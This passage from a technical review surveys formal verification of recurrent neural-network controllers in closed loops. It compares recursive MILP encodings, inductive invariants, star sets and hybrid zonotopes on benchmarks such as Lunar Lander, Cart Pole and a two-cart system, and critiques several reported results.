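Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land between two flags in the wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 ReLUs. It took as input the lander's position and angle and whether each leg touched the ground, and it either fired one of three engines or did nothing. The property limited the lander's tilt after t steps to π/30, π/20 or π/10 radians (6°, 9° or 18°). Each method had up to 10,000 seconds per problem on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory.

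| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify), seconds | Recursive MILP, seconds | Recursive MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | Timed out | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | Timed out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | Timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

These times contradict the earlier remark that unrolling scales well. Unrolling's solving time rose nearly fivefold between steps 4 and 5, and it solved nothing from step 6 onwards. The comparison does not directly rerun the 2019 method, because that method covers only one recurrent layer and this policy has two. Hosseini and colleagues also do not specify whether they used input on start or the faster input on demand.

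The recursive encoding gave the largest improvement and was about 100 times faster than unrolling at step 5. Adding bounds and adaptive splitting made it another 1.5 to 1.6 times faster at step 5 and 3.5 to 4.1 times faster at step 10. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain at later steps as around an order of magnitude, but the gain in their reported times is smaller. Bound propagation alone solved every problem at steps 1 and 2 and one of the three at step 3. After step 3, every problem needed the MILP.

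The newest method's solving time still grows quickly with the horizon, increasing by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 per step between steps 5 and 10. At that rate, it would reach the 10,000-second limit before step 20. The recurrent quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues runs 100 times a second, so 20 steps would cover a fifth of a second of flight.

The same pattern holds with several policies in the loop. Hosseini and colleagues also tested two and four simulated agents that had to reach landmarks, each with a policy of two recurrent layers of eight units. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the horizon, which went up to nine steps. They also proved some properties for any number of steps, using inductive invariants and related techniques instead of a longer horizon.

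### Whether the proof covers the real plant

Both encodings are exact only for piecewise-linear plants. The equations for the pendulum and the lander contain sines and cosines, so the experiments use piecewise-linear approximations of these functions.

For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate the sine and cosine, because a MILP can represent such networks in the same way as the policy. Their 2018 paper allows accuracy to be measured by the average error over a sample of inputs, which can be small even when the error at some input is large. Hosseini and colleagues note that piecewise-linear approximations can be as precise as desired, but they do not report the error of the ones they used. In both cases the constraints do not account for the approximation error, so the proofs apply only to the approximate plants.

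A small error in approximating the sine can grow as the pendulum's equations are applied repeatedly. At each step, the angular velocity increases by 0.75 sin θ + 0.15u, where θ is the angle from vertical and u is the push, and the angle then increases by 0.05 times the new angular velocity. If the approximate sine is always 0.01 too high, the calculated angle near the upright position is wrong by less than 0.0004 radians after one step. After eight steps with the same pushes, the error is about 0.017 radians, because gravity amplifies any deviation. That is more than a third of the smallest tolerance in the test, π/70 or 0.045 radians.

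The error can also change what the policy does. If it makes the policy push right instead of left once, the angular velocity changes by another 0.3 radians per second. The 2018 paper notes that the approximation matters more, and has to be finer, as the number of steps increases.

Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs, because an engineer can replay a counterexample on the original equations but cannot replay the infinitely many runs that a proof covers. The three-step failure that RNSVerify found ended at an angle of −0.046 radians and an angular velocity of −0.472 radians per second. Applying the same three pushes in the original equations gives −0.046 and −0.473. The failure is therefore almost certainly real, unless the small difference changes one of the policy's choices.

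In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to approximating the plant, and name the 2018 pendulum method among those it applies to. Their method accounts for the approximation error in the proof. It rewrites the plant's equations as a series of simple functions and, like the FABRIC strategy, puts piecewise-linear bounds above and below each nonlinear one. The MILP lets v take any value between the bounds on sin θ, instead of setting it equal to an approximation. The method also moves the bounds slightly apart to allow for rounding errors in their calculation.

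Bounding the sine with line segments makes the method incomplete, because the solver may find a violation that depends on a value of v that the real sine never takes. Using more segments tightens the bounds and makes such false alarms rarer, but it also makes the MILP harder to solve.

OVERT and *Closing the Loop* (2026), a more recent method for nonlinear plants, both assume a memoryless policy. Combining OVERT's bounds with the recursive MILP looks straightforward in principle, because the recursive program already allows several possible next plant states. It could treat the gap between two bounds on a sine as uncertainty, like the wind in Lunar Lander. However, the plant would need extra variables at every step in addition to the policy's, and the Lunar Lander running times are already so long that adding many more would be impractical.

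OVERT can also reach longer horizons by replacing the constraints accumulated over several steps with a box that contains all the reachable states, then starting a new program from that box. With a recurrent policy, the box would have to include the hidden state and would lose the relation between the hidden state and the plant's state. Zhang and Xu instead carry sets forward as hybrid zonotopes, which can contain binary variables.

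## Inductive invariants for unlimited running time

A proof over a fixed horizon does not cover later steps. Suppose a policy's hidden state counts time steps, h′ = h + 1, and its action is u = ReLU(h − 100). A plant with x′ = x + u that starts at 0 stays there for the first 100 steps, then moves away faster and faster. A 100-step proof that the plant stays at 0 would be correct but would miss this later motion. A memoryless policy could not make this plant start moving after a delay, because it repeats its action for as long as the plant stays still.

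Extending a finite verification horizon still leaves later steps unverified. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, attributes the finite horizons of closed-loop tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 to approximation errors that compound from step to step. *Closing the Loop* also defines safety only up to a fixed number of steps.

An inductive invariant is a set of joint states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. If the set contains no unsafe state, the loop never becomes unsafe. The verifier has to analyse only one step of F, the map that combines policy and plant, however long the controller will run.

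An inductive invariant has to constrain the memory as well as the plant. In the toy loop from the first section, which swaps position and memory at every step, the square where both lie between 0 and 1 is an invariant. Bounding only the position is not enough, because the next swap can replace it with a memory value outside that range.

### What no algorithm can decide

Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every unbounded property. Their proof uses the fact that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Whether the machine ever halts then depends on whether the loop ever reaches a certain state, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

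The theorem rules out a sound method that always gives an answer, but not one that sometimes returns "unknown". If a property such as "the position never exceeds 1" is false, some run violates it after finitely many steps, and a complete bounded method that checks successively longer horizons will eventually find that run. If the property is true, the search may go on forever without finding a proof.

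Hosseini and colleagues work out which kinds of finite evidence can settle which properties. For the two most common ones, the options are:

| Property | Evidence that proves it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop always stays safe | An invariant with no unsafe states | A run that becomes unsafe |
| The loop eventually reaches a goal | A horizon within which every run reaches it | A run that repeats forever without reaching it, or an invariant that excludes the goal |

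### The snapshot network

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use invariants to analyse a plain ReLU network in open loop, with inputs from a known range. They convert the RNN into a feedforward "snapshot network" that represents a single, unspecified time step:

- each memory unit becomes an ordinary input m, with the same weights as before;
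- one extra input, t, represents the time step and can be any real number from 1 to the horizon;
- an invariant limits each m in terms of t.

The snapshot network has only one more neuron than the RNN, whatever the horizon. A verifier for feedforward networks searches for values of t, m and the other inputs that violate the property. If it finds none, the property holds at every step up to the horizon. If it finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the RNN may not have that value of m at time t.

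The running example has one memory unit. Its output is y = ReLU(m + x), and y becomes the memory m at the next step. The memory starts at 0, the input x lies between −3 and 3, and the property to verify is that y stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1), where t is the step number.

At t = 1 the memory and its bound are both 0, so the invariant holds at the start. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) at some step t, then m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, and so is y. Since y is the next memory and the bound for step t + 1 is also 3t, the invariant is inductive. The verifier proves the inductive step automatically by searching the snapshot network for a violation. The invariant implies that m is at most 12 for t up to 5, so y is at most 15 and the property holds.

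The tool, RnnVerify, searches for linear invariants of the form α(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β(t − 1). For a single memory unit, it finds the upper slope β by binary search. If the inductive check fails, it tries a larger slope. If the check succeeds but the bound is too loose to prove the property, it tries a smaller one. When a layer has several units, they affect each other, so loosening one bound can invalidate another that had already passed. RnnVerify therefore uses a MILP to choose all the layer's slopes together.

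A bound can be true at every step and still fail the inductive check. Jacoby and colleagues extend their example with a second unit that adds up the outputs of the first, and give 9(t − 1) as an invariant for its memory over five steps. The true memory never exceeds this bound, but the check fails at t = 4. The bound allows a memory of 27 there, and adding a new input of 12 gives 39, which exceeds the bound of 36 for step 5. A slope of 12 passes the check but allows an output of 63 at step 5, above the example's limit of 60. The true maximum output is 45, so the property holds, but no straight-line bound of this kind can prove it.

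### The speaker-recognition tests

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. Each network had about 220 neurons, but only two to eight had memory, and most of the rest were in five memoryless layers of 32. For each network, the team took 25 inputs of 40 numbers and repeated each input at every step, allowing each number to vary by up to 0.01 each time. The tool had to prove, for sequences of 2 to 20 steps, that the second-ranked speaker could not overtake the first by the last step.

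RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%) and left the rest undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds, on a six-core Intel Xeon E5 machine with 3 GB of memory. The number of proofs depended strongly on the size of the memory:

| Memory units | Proved at 2 steps | At 5 steps | At 10 steps | At 20 steps | Average seconds at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8.6 |
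| 2 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 264.4 |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 24.3 |
| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71.3 |

The method proved almost nothing beyond three steps when the network had eight memory units in one layer. The recurrent quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues has 16 memory units, in a gated layer that RnnVerify does not support.

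The running time depends much less on the sequence length than it does with unrolling. On a smaller network, RnnVerify solved a 180-step problem in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which uses unrolling, had not finished after 24 hours.

These proofs all still have a finite horizon, because the bounds loosen with time. A bound of the form β(t − 1) is 0 at the first step, so if the memory ever becomes positive, β must be positive too, and the bound grows forever. Jacoby and colleagues give this growth as the reason longer sequences were harder to prove, since the actual values usually do not grow much.

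### Free inputs and control loops

In the running example, the bound grows because the output itself can grow. If the input is 3 at every step, the output at step t is 3t, which reaches 18 at step 6. So no invariant can prove a permanent limit of 16 on the output while the inputs can take any value in their range.

In a control loop, observations cannot vary freely, because each one depends on past actions. Suppose the same network controls a plant whose next observation is 3 minus the network's latest output, so x = 3 − m. At the first step, m = 0 and x = 3, so the output is 3. From then on, m = 3 and x = 0, so the output stays at 3. The set where m lies between 0 and 3 and x = 3 − m is an invariant with no time limit. An open-loop analysis ignores the relation between x and m, so its bound still rises by 3 per step.

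The input range is also harder to justify in a closed loop. An open-loop proof assumes that the observations stay between −3 and 3. Proving this for a real plant requires a bound on the actions, but the actions depend on the observations. An invariant over the joint state avoids this circularity by bounding the observations and actions together.

### Invariants for a decision-making network

Some open-loop invariants do not grow with time. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues found such invariants for a plain RNN with seven state neurons in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020). The network models a laboratory task in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. It runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 for the response.

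Their method describes the reachable set as a collection of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. Each ReLU can cut a polytope in two, so the collection can grow exponentially. To stop this growth, the method tries to turn a polytope into an invariant. It computes where the polytope goes in one step, and if the result lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. Otherwise it moves the faces outwards until the polytope contains the result, then repeats the check. It stops if the polytope grows to include unsafe states. The permitted inputs change between the evidence and response phases, so each phase needs its own invariant.

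One property was that consistent evidence for one direction always leads to the matching choice. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 30 ranges of evidence, allowing up to 100 minutes for each on a single processor thread. Simple interval arithmetic settled 19 in 0.2 seconds on average. The method solved eight of the 11 harder ranges when it used invariants, taking 19 minutes on average, but only four when it did not. Three ranges remained unsolved because the polytopes acquired about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV, which represents sets differently, solved those three in half a second each.

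The other property was that a single strong reading in the opposite direction could not change the choice. Invariants helped less here. The method solved 23 of 48 ranges, while NNV's exact analysis solved 29. The polytope calculations are also sensitive to rounding errors, which Zhang and colleagues consider insignificant but do not bound.

### Minimal and maximal invariants in closed loop

Hosseini and Lomuscio published the first sound algorithm for proving "always" properties of recurrent policies in closed loop. It collects every action the policy could take, after any history, while the plant stays in the safe set. It then checks that none of these actions can take the plant out of the set.

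This test is too strict for many safe loops because it pairs every action with every plant state. In the toy loop, where position and memory are both between 0 and 1, the test fails because it allows an action of +1 at position 1, though the real policy never takes that action there.

The later algorithm by Hosseini and colleagues keeps the plant and memory together and searches for an invariant in two ways. To find the minimal invariant, it begins with the starting states, applies F repeatedly, and stops when a step adds no new states. In the toy loop, the starting states have positions between 0 and 1 and a memory of 0. One step later, the position is 0 and the memory is between 0 and 1. The next step leads back to the starting set, so the search is complete. The result contains only states that real runs reach, so it is the smallest possible invariant.

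This search may never finish, even for a simple loop. If a plant starts at exactly 1 and halves its position at every step, it reaches a new position each time, so the set of reached positions keeps growing.

The maximal invariant handles this case by starting with all the joint states under consideration and applying F until every remaining state satisfies the property. The algorithm also checks the early steps from the actual starting states. For the halving plant, suppose the positions start between −8 and 8 and the property is that the position stays between −1 and 1. Three steps shrink the range to exactly −1 to 1, which completes the proof. The method requires that no step leads out of the initial set, so an engineer has to choose suitable limits for a ReLU memory, which has no upper bound of its own.

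A maximal invariant also helps with controllers that are already running. Once the controller has run for as many steps as the search took, the property holds for any initial memory contents within the limits.

### The Cart Pole results

Hosseini and colleagues tested both searches on Cart Pole, a simulation in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The policy observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The property was that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle never exceeds a set limit, which was π/40, π/30, π/20 or π/10 radians (4.5°, 6°, 9° or 18°). Each search covered up to nine steps and had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

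- The policy with two recurrent layers of 16 ReLUs satisfied all four limits, with proofs that took 5.3 to 11.7 seconds.
- The policy with one layer of 16 violated all four, and the tool needed 2.0 to 2.7 seconds to find each violation.
- The policy with one layer of 32 was much harder. The tool found a minimal invariant for π/40 in 41.3 seconds but timed out on π/30 and π/10.

Every result required the recursive MILP. The policy with the most units per layer was the hardest, although the two-layer policy has as many units in total.

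The results for the 32-unit policy are hard to reconcile. A pole whose angle never exceeds π/40 never exceeds π/30 either, so the first proof should have settled the other limits. The result for the two-layer policy is more convincing because it is the same for all four limits. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that this policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, but the formula they print limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would not violate it.

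These proofs also concern a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant rather than the real plant, but invariants can handle the approximation error in a way that bounded proofs cannot. If every step from the invariant ends inside it by a margin larger than the model's one-step error, the same set is an invariant for the real plant. Errors do not build up, because the check covers every starting point in the set. For the halving plant, one step takes the range from −1 to 1 into the range from −½ to ½, so the invariant tolerates an error of up to ½ per step. The minimal invariant of the toy loop has no such margin because it consists of two line segments, and even a tiny error could move the state off them.

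### Lasso search and the pendulum

A verifier can refute a claim that the loop eventually reaches a goal by finding a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier joint state of plant and memory without reaching the goal. The loop can then repeat the same cycle forever. In the toy loop, a plant that starts at position 1 with an empty memory returns to that joint state after two steps, so it never reaches position 2. The search needs exact reachable sets, because an over-approximation may contain cycles that no real run follows.

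The published algorithm reports a lasso whenever the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. This can be wrong, because different runs may reach the shared state at those two times. Suppose a plant starts anywhere between 0 and 10, moves up by 1 at each step, and has to reach 100. The sets at steps 0 and 1 overlap between 1 and 10, yet every run reaches 100. A sound implementation must require a single run to be in the same state at both times. The recursive MILP can express this because it has separate variables for each step of a run.

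Lassos are also rare in loops that settle gradually. The halving plant never revisits an earlier position, so a lasso search returns "unknown". The invariant from −1 to 1 immediately proves that the plant never reaches 2.

Hosseini and colleagues used lasso search on a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position. The policy observes the free end's position, but not its speed, and applies a torque between −2 and 2. The property was that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is fully upright and ε was 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. The tool searched up to 20 steps ahead, and could also prove the property by showing that every run reaches the goal within those 20 steps.

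| Policy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|
| One layer of 10 ReLUs | 32–183 |
| One layer of 20 ReLUs | 2,156–6,903 |
| Two layers of 10 ReLUs | 8,626 for ε = 0.15; timed out on the other three |

Hosseini and colleagues report that the smallest policy controlled the pendulum worst. Increasing the layer from 10 to 20 units made the analysis at least 30 times slower for every value of ε. Bound propagation alone settled none of the problems.

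### Barrier functions and control envelopes

Control engineers often describe an invariant with a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state. In one common form, B is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and no step takes the loop from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant. For the toy loop, B(x, h) = max(|x − ½|, |h − ½|) − ½ is at most 0 exactly on the square where x and h both lie between 0 and 1. Swapping x and h leaves B unchanged, so no step can leave the square.

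Recent work trains neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but usually defines them on the plant's state alone. Two examples are *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), which considers barrier functions built from ReLU networks, and *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), which covers repairs to a policy or barrier function that fails. With a recurrent policy, the barrier function B also needs the hidden state as an input, which makes it harder to find and check. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) includes recurrent networks, but uses invariant sets to prove stability.

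*Vancomycert* describes another way to prove safety over unlimited running time, a method called VerSAILLE. An engineer first uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X to show that the plant stays safe forever if every action obeys a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state of the plant. A tool that analyzes the network without the plant then proves that the policy always chooses a permitted action. VerSAILLE has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance.

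With a recurrent policy, the envelope would not need to constrain the memory, but the check on the network would have to cover every hidden state that can occur. For a tanh layer, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, the engineer could try the crude box with those bounds, but ReLU outputs have no upper bound, so the engineer would first have to find an invariant for the memory.

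## Propagating sets through recurrent layers

If the horizon is fixed, a verifier can bound a controller's memory without an invariant by computing the reachable set one step at a time. This method, called set propagation, avoids unrolling the network and lets an engineer inspect the reachable set at every step.

A recurrent layer computes h′ = ReLU(Wh + Vo + b), where h is the previous hidden state, o is the current observation, W and V are weight matrices, and b is a constant vector. To propagate a set through the layer, a verifier applies the affine map Wh + Vo + b to the set and then applies ReLU to each unit. The accuracy of the result depends largely on whether the set represents h and o jointly rather than separately.

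### Keeping the hidden state and the input together

Suppose a policy has one hidden unit, with h′ = ReLU(h + o) and u = 1 − 2h′. It controls a plant with x′ = x + u, and the sensor reports the position exactly, so o = x. The plant starts at a position s between 0 and 1, and the hidden state starts at h = 0.

- After one step, the memory is s and the position is s + 1 − 2s = 1 − s.
- After two steps, the memory is s + (1 − s) = 1 and the position is (1 − s) − 1 = −s.

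The position after two steps therefore lies between −1 and 0.

After the first step, memory and position each range from 0 to 1, but they always add up to 1. A verifier that stores only the two ranges loses this constraint and allows impossible states, such as a memory of 1 at position 1. It then computes a range of 0 to 2 for the next memory, although the true value is 1. The next position is x + 1 − 2(h + x) = 1 − x − 2h, for which the verifier computes a range of −2 to 1, three times as wide as the true range.

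The true pairs (h, x) form a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), while the two ranges cover the whole square around it. A good set representation has to describe slanted shapes like this segment in many dimensions without requiring much computation. Polytopes can describe them, but the ones Zhang and colleagues used for their decision-making network sometimes gained too many faces to handle.

### Star sets

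A star set describes its points through variables. It has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and one variable αᵢ for each basis vector. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

whose variables satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cα ≤ d. The line segment in the example is the star (h, x) = (0, 1) + α(1, −1) with α between 0 and 1. Adding the two coordinates gives α + 1 − α = 1, so the relation survives into the next step.

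An affine map changes only a star set's centre and basis vectors, and cutting the set along a flat boundary adds one inequality. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of the same name, says that star sets are much faster than polyhedra because these two operations are easy.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) extended star sets to plain RNNs with ReLUs. Its exact method splits a star in two at each unstable ReLU. Where the ReLU's input is negative, the method sets that coordinate to zero, and it leaves the other part unchanged. With n hidden units and p outputs, the number of stars after T steps can reach 2^(Tn + p). Eight hidden units over five steps could produce about a trillion stars, before counting splits at the outputs.

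The approximate method keeps a single star. If an unstable ReLU has an input z between L and U, the method represents its output y by a new variable with three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

These constraints describe a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U), the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph. Finding the tightest L and U takes two linear programs per unit, but a quicker estimate uses only the ranges of the star's variables. The user sets a relaxation factor, which determines how many units get the quick estimate, from none at 0% to all at 100%.

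Both methods add each new input by a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another, so the new input gets its own variables. This is right in open loop, where an attacker can alter each input independently. In the example loop, however, the memory would be α₁ and the position 1 − α₂, so their sum would again range from 0 to 2. The result would still be sound if the input sets contained every possible observation, but it would be as loose as the two separate ranges. A closed-loop version would have to store the plant and memory in one star with shared variables.

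### Open-loop tests on speaker recognition

Tran and colleagues ran open-loop tests on the speaker-recognition networks, inputs and sequence lengths that Jacoby and colleagues had used for RnnVerify. The network had to name the same speaker at the last step. They used a computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor and 64 GB of memory.

On a smaller network with one recurrent layer, the exact method took an average of 25 seconds per input at 20 steps, about a tenth of the time that unrolling took. Times varied widely, from less than a second for 19 inputs to 378 seconds for the slowest. For that input, the number of stars grew about elevenfold every five steps, from 3 at five steps to 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20.

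The approximate method gave these results on the six larger networks, with average times per input:

| Memory units | Proved at 5 steps | Proved at 20 steps | Seconds at 20 steps | Proved at 20 steps, 100% relaxation | Seconds, 100% relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 23 | 0.08 | 23 | 0.05 |
| 2 + 2 in two layers | 23 | 9 | 92 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | 0.13 | 24 | 0.05 |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 22 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 0.33 |
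| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 21 | 509 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 0.07 |

The clearest gain is on the network with eight memory units, where RnnVerify had failed on almost all the longer sequences. Across the four networks with the most memory units and all sequence lengths, the full results add up to 1,666 proofs out of 1,900, compared with 968 for RnnVerify. (Tran and colleagues give totals of 1,672 and 1,241, but the second figure does not match their own detailed results.)

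A second recurrent layer makes the method much slower. On the network with 4 + 4 units at 20 steps, it took 509 seconds per input and proved 21 cases, while RnnVerify took 2.6 seconds and proved 8. The abstract's claim that the approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster therefore holds only for some networks and sequence lengths.

The tests also cast doubt on RnnVerify's proofs. RnnVerify certified all 25 inputs of the small network at every length, but the exact star method found violations for 12 of them at 20 steps. The two tools may have checked different properties. Jacoby and colleagues asked only whether the runner-up could overtake the first speaker, whereas Tran and colleagues counted any change of speaker. But that would not explain why RnnVerify still certified all 25 inputs when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted variation from 0.01 to 1. Running the network on a few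 of the counterexamples would show which tool is wrong.

### Sparse stars

Star sets for RNNs grow with the length of the sequence because each step adds variables and constraints. Zhang and Xu credit Choi, Li and colleagues' *Reachability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) with making the method more scalable by using sparse star sets. Tran, Choi and colleagues explain in *StarV* that this representation saves memory by removing dependent basis vectors and storing the constraint matrix in a compressed format for matrices that are mostly zeros. It can also reduce the number of variables according to their depth level, but this loosens the bounds.

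The *StarV* experiment is another open-loop robustness test, on an LSTM and a GRU that classify images of handwritten digits using sequences of only two steps. Sparse stars proved the most cases when linear programs supplied the bounds, and the fewest when the tool used quick estimates and removed as many variables as possible. auto_LiRPA, which uses bound propagation with linear bounds on the gates, matched the best version for small perturbations but proved fewer cases for larger ones. For control loops, *StarV* describes feedforward controllers and leaves temporal properties of recurrent networks to future work.

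### Hybrid zonotopes

A star is convex, so an exact analysis may need thousands of them. A hybrid zonotope can hold many convex pieces in one set because some of its variables act as switches. It contains every point

c + Gξ + Hβ

where each number in ξ lies between −1 and 1, each number in β is either −1 or 1, and together they satisfy linear equations Aξ + Bβ = d. The columns of G are the continuous generators and those of H the binary generators. Fixing all the switches leaves one convex piece, so N switches can represent up to 2 to the power N pieces.

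The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments. For each unstable ReLU, Zhang and Xu's method adds one binary generator to select between the segments, along with four continuous generators and three equations. The set's description therefore grows linearly with the number of unstable ReLUs, while the number of stars can grow exponentially. Checking whether the set contains an unsafe state is harder because it requires solving a MILP. In the worst case, the solver still has to consider every combination of binary values.

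The method finds the unstable ReLUs with CROWN, a form of bound propagation. Loose bounds make more ReLUs appear unstable, which adds unnecessary switches to the sets, but the sets remain exact.

Unlike the star methods for RNNs, this method works in closed loop. At each layer, it pairs the layer's previous hidden state with its current input and keeps only pairs that come from the same starting state, an operation Zhang and Xu call the constrained product. It can do this because the sets of hidden states and inputs share variables and equations. In the example loop, the memory is ½ + ½ξ and the position is ½ − ½ξ, with the same ξ in both, so their sum is always 1.

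### Forward and backward reachable sets

The method's final result is the state-pair set, which contains every pair (x₁, x_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. In the example loop, the state-pair set after two steps consists of all pairs (s, −s) with s between 0 and 1.

This set of state pairs can be used to find both forward and backward reachable sets. The forward reachable set consists of the second states of all pairs whose first state lies in the starting set. The backward reachable set consists of the first states of all pairs whose second state lies in a target region. In the example, if positions below −0.8 are unsafe, the backward set contains every starting position above 0.8.

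Zhang and Xu recommend forward sets for proving safety. A forward analysis usually starts from a small set, whereas a backward analysis needs state pairs for the whole region of interest, where more ReLUs are likely to be unstable. Backward sets are more useful after a proof fails because they contain all the unsafe starting states, while a MILP solver normally returns one counterexample. However, each pair begins with zero memory, so the backward set does not show which states are dangerous for a controller that is already running.

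Zhang and Xu present this as the first result to unify forward and backward reachability for recurrent networks in closed loop. The backward sets are the main addition, because the recursive MILP of Hosseini and colleagues already solves forward reachability exactly for piecewise-linear loops.

### Limiting the number of switches

The triangle relaxation also works for hybrid zonotopes and needs no switch. Zhang and Xu let the user choose how many switches to allow, then give them to the ReLUs whose triangles have the largest area, which is −LU/2 for an input between L and U. They rank all unstable ReLUs together, across layers and time steps. A ReLU with an input between −1 and 2 has a triangle of area 1, and one with an input between −0.1 and 5 has a triangle of area 0.25, so the first has priority.

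Tran and colleagues also rank ReLUs by triangle area to choose which bounds to tighten, but their printed formula is U(U − L)/2. It gives these two ReLUs scores of 3 and 12.75, which reverses their order. The mistake could waste computing time or loosen the result, but it does not affect soundness.

Allowing more switches never makes Zhang and Xu's sets larger, and the sets are exact once every unstable ReLU has a switch. They illustrate this with a 10-unit RNN that imitates a whole control loop, in which a controller pushes a mass along a line. The computed set at step 5 shrinks as the limit on switches rises through five values.

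The triangle's area measures the error at one ReLU but not how that error spreads. In a recurrent loop, an early error passes through every later step. Later ReLUs often have wider input ranges, and therefore higher scores, so they may rank above earlier ReLUs even where switching an earlier one would help more. Zhang and Xu note that their method can use other ranking rules.

### The two-cart test

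Zhang and Xu's main test has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a force acting on each. The state consists of each cart's position and velocity. The original controller uses model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising the carts' predicted motion. Zhang and Xu trained one plain RNN with 4 hidden units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate the controller, then connected the two networks in a loop.

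The first cart starts between −1.5 and −1 and the second between 0.5 and 1, both with velocities between 0.25 and 0.5. The analysis runs to step 5. Since the start counts as step 1 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, this covers four transitions, or 0.4 seconds of motion.

| Step | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |

The state-pair set at step 5 needs 9 binary generators, 40 continuous generators and 27 equations, and represents up to 512 pieces. The 12 hidden units appear 48 times over the four transitions, so bound propagation settled most of these cases. Allowing nine binary generators gave the exact sets, while allowing two gave larger sets that contained them. Zhang and Xu also chose an unsafe region near the centre and computed the starting states that reach it at step 5, and the states in between.

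The test ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-11400F processor and 32 GB of memory, but the paper reports no computing times. The test is also much smaller than the Lunar Lander comparison, so it shows that the method works on a small loop but gives little evidence of how far it scales.

### From the RNN model to the real plant

The computed sets are exact for the two connected networks. If the 8-unit network will run on the machine as the controller, substituting it for the original controller does not weaken the proof. But the 4-unit network is only a model of the carts, and Zhang and Xu do not report how accurate it is.

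The printed equations give reason to doubt the fit, because the plant network receives only the forces and its hidden state always starts at zero. If the controller applies the same first pair of forces from two different starting states of the carts, the model therefore predicts the same next state for both.

The unsafe runs also look implausible. To reach the unsafe region, the first cart has to move at least 0.9 units in 0.4 seconds, an average speed of at least 2.25. Its speed is at most 0.5 at the start and 0.12 at the end, so a real cart would have to accelerate hard and brake within four control steps.

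A proof about the real carts would need a bound e_t on how far the real state at each step t can be from the model's prediction, for every permitted start and every sequence of forces the controller might apply. The verifier could then add an unknown error of up to e_t to each of the controller's observations and enlarge the final reachable set by the same amount. This would also account for the error's effect on later actions. It would add four continuous variables per step, one for each number in the state, and the wider ranges could make more ReLUs unstable.

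As with the approximated sines, an average error on test data is not enough. General approximation theorems do not supply e_t either. Sanfelice proves in *HyRNN* that a recurrent network can approximate, to any chosen precision over a bounded time, certain systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The theorem concerns a network constructed for that purpose, so it gives no error bound for one trained on data.

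For the two carts, the engineer could remove both the model error and the plant network's ReLUs by replacing that network with the carts' own equations. These equations are linear, so one time step with constant forces is an affine map, which a hybrid zonotope represents exactly apart from rounding. For nonlinear plants, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, over-approximate backward reachable sets from the plant model itself. Zhang and Xu expect their recurrent method to extend to such models.

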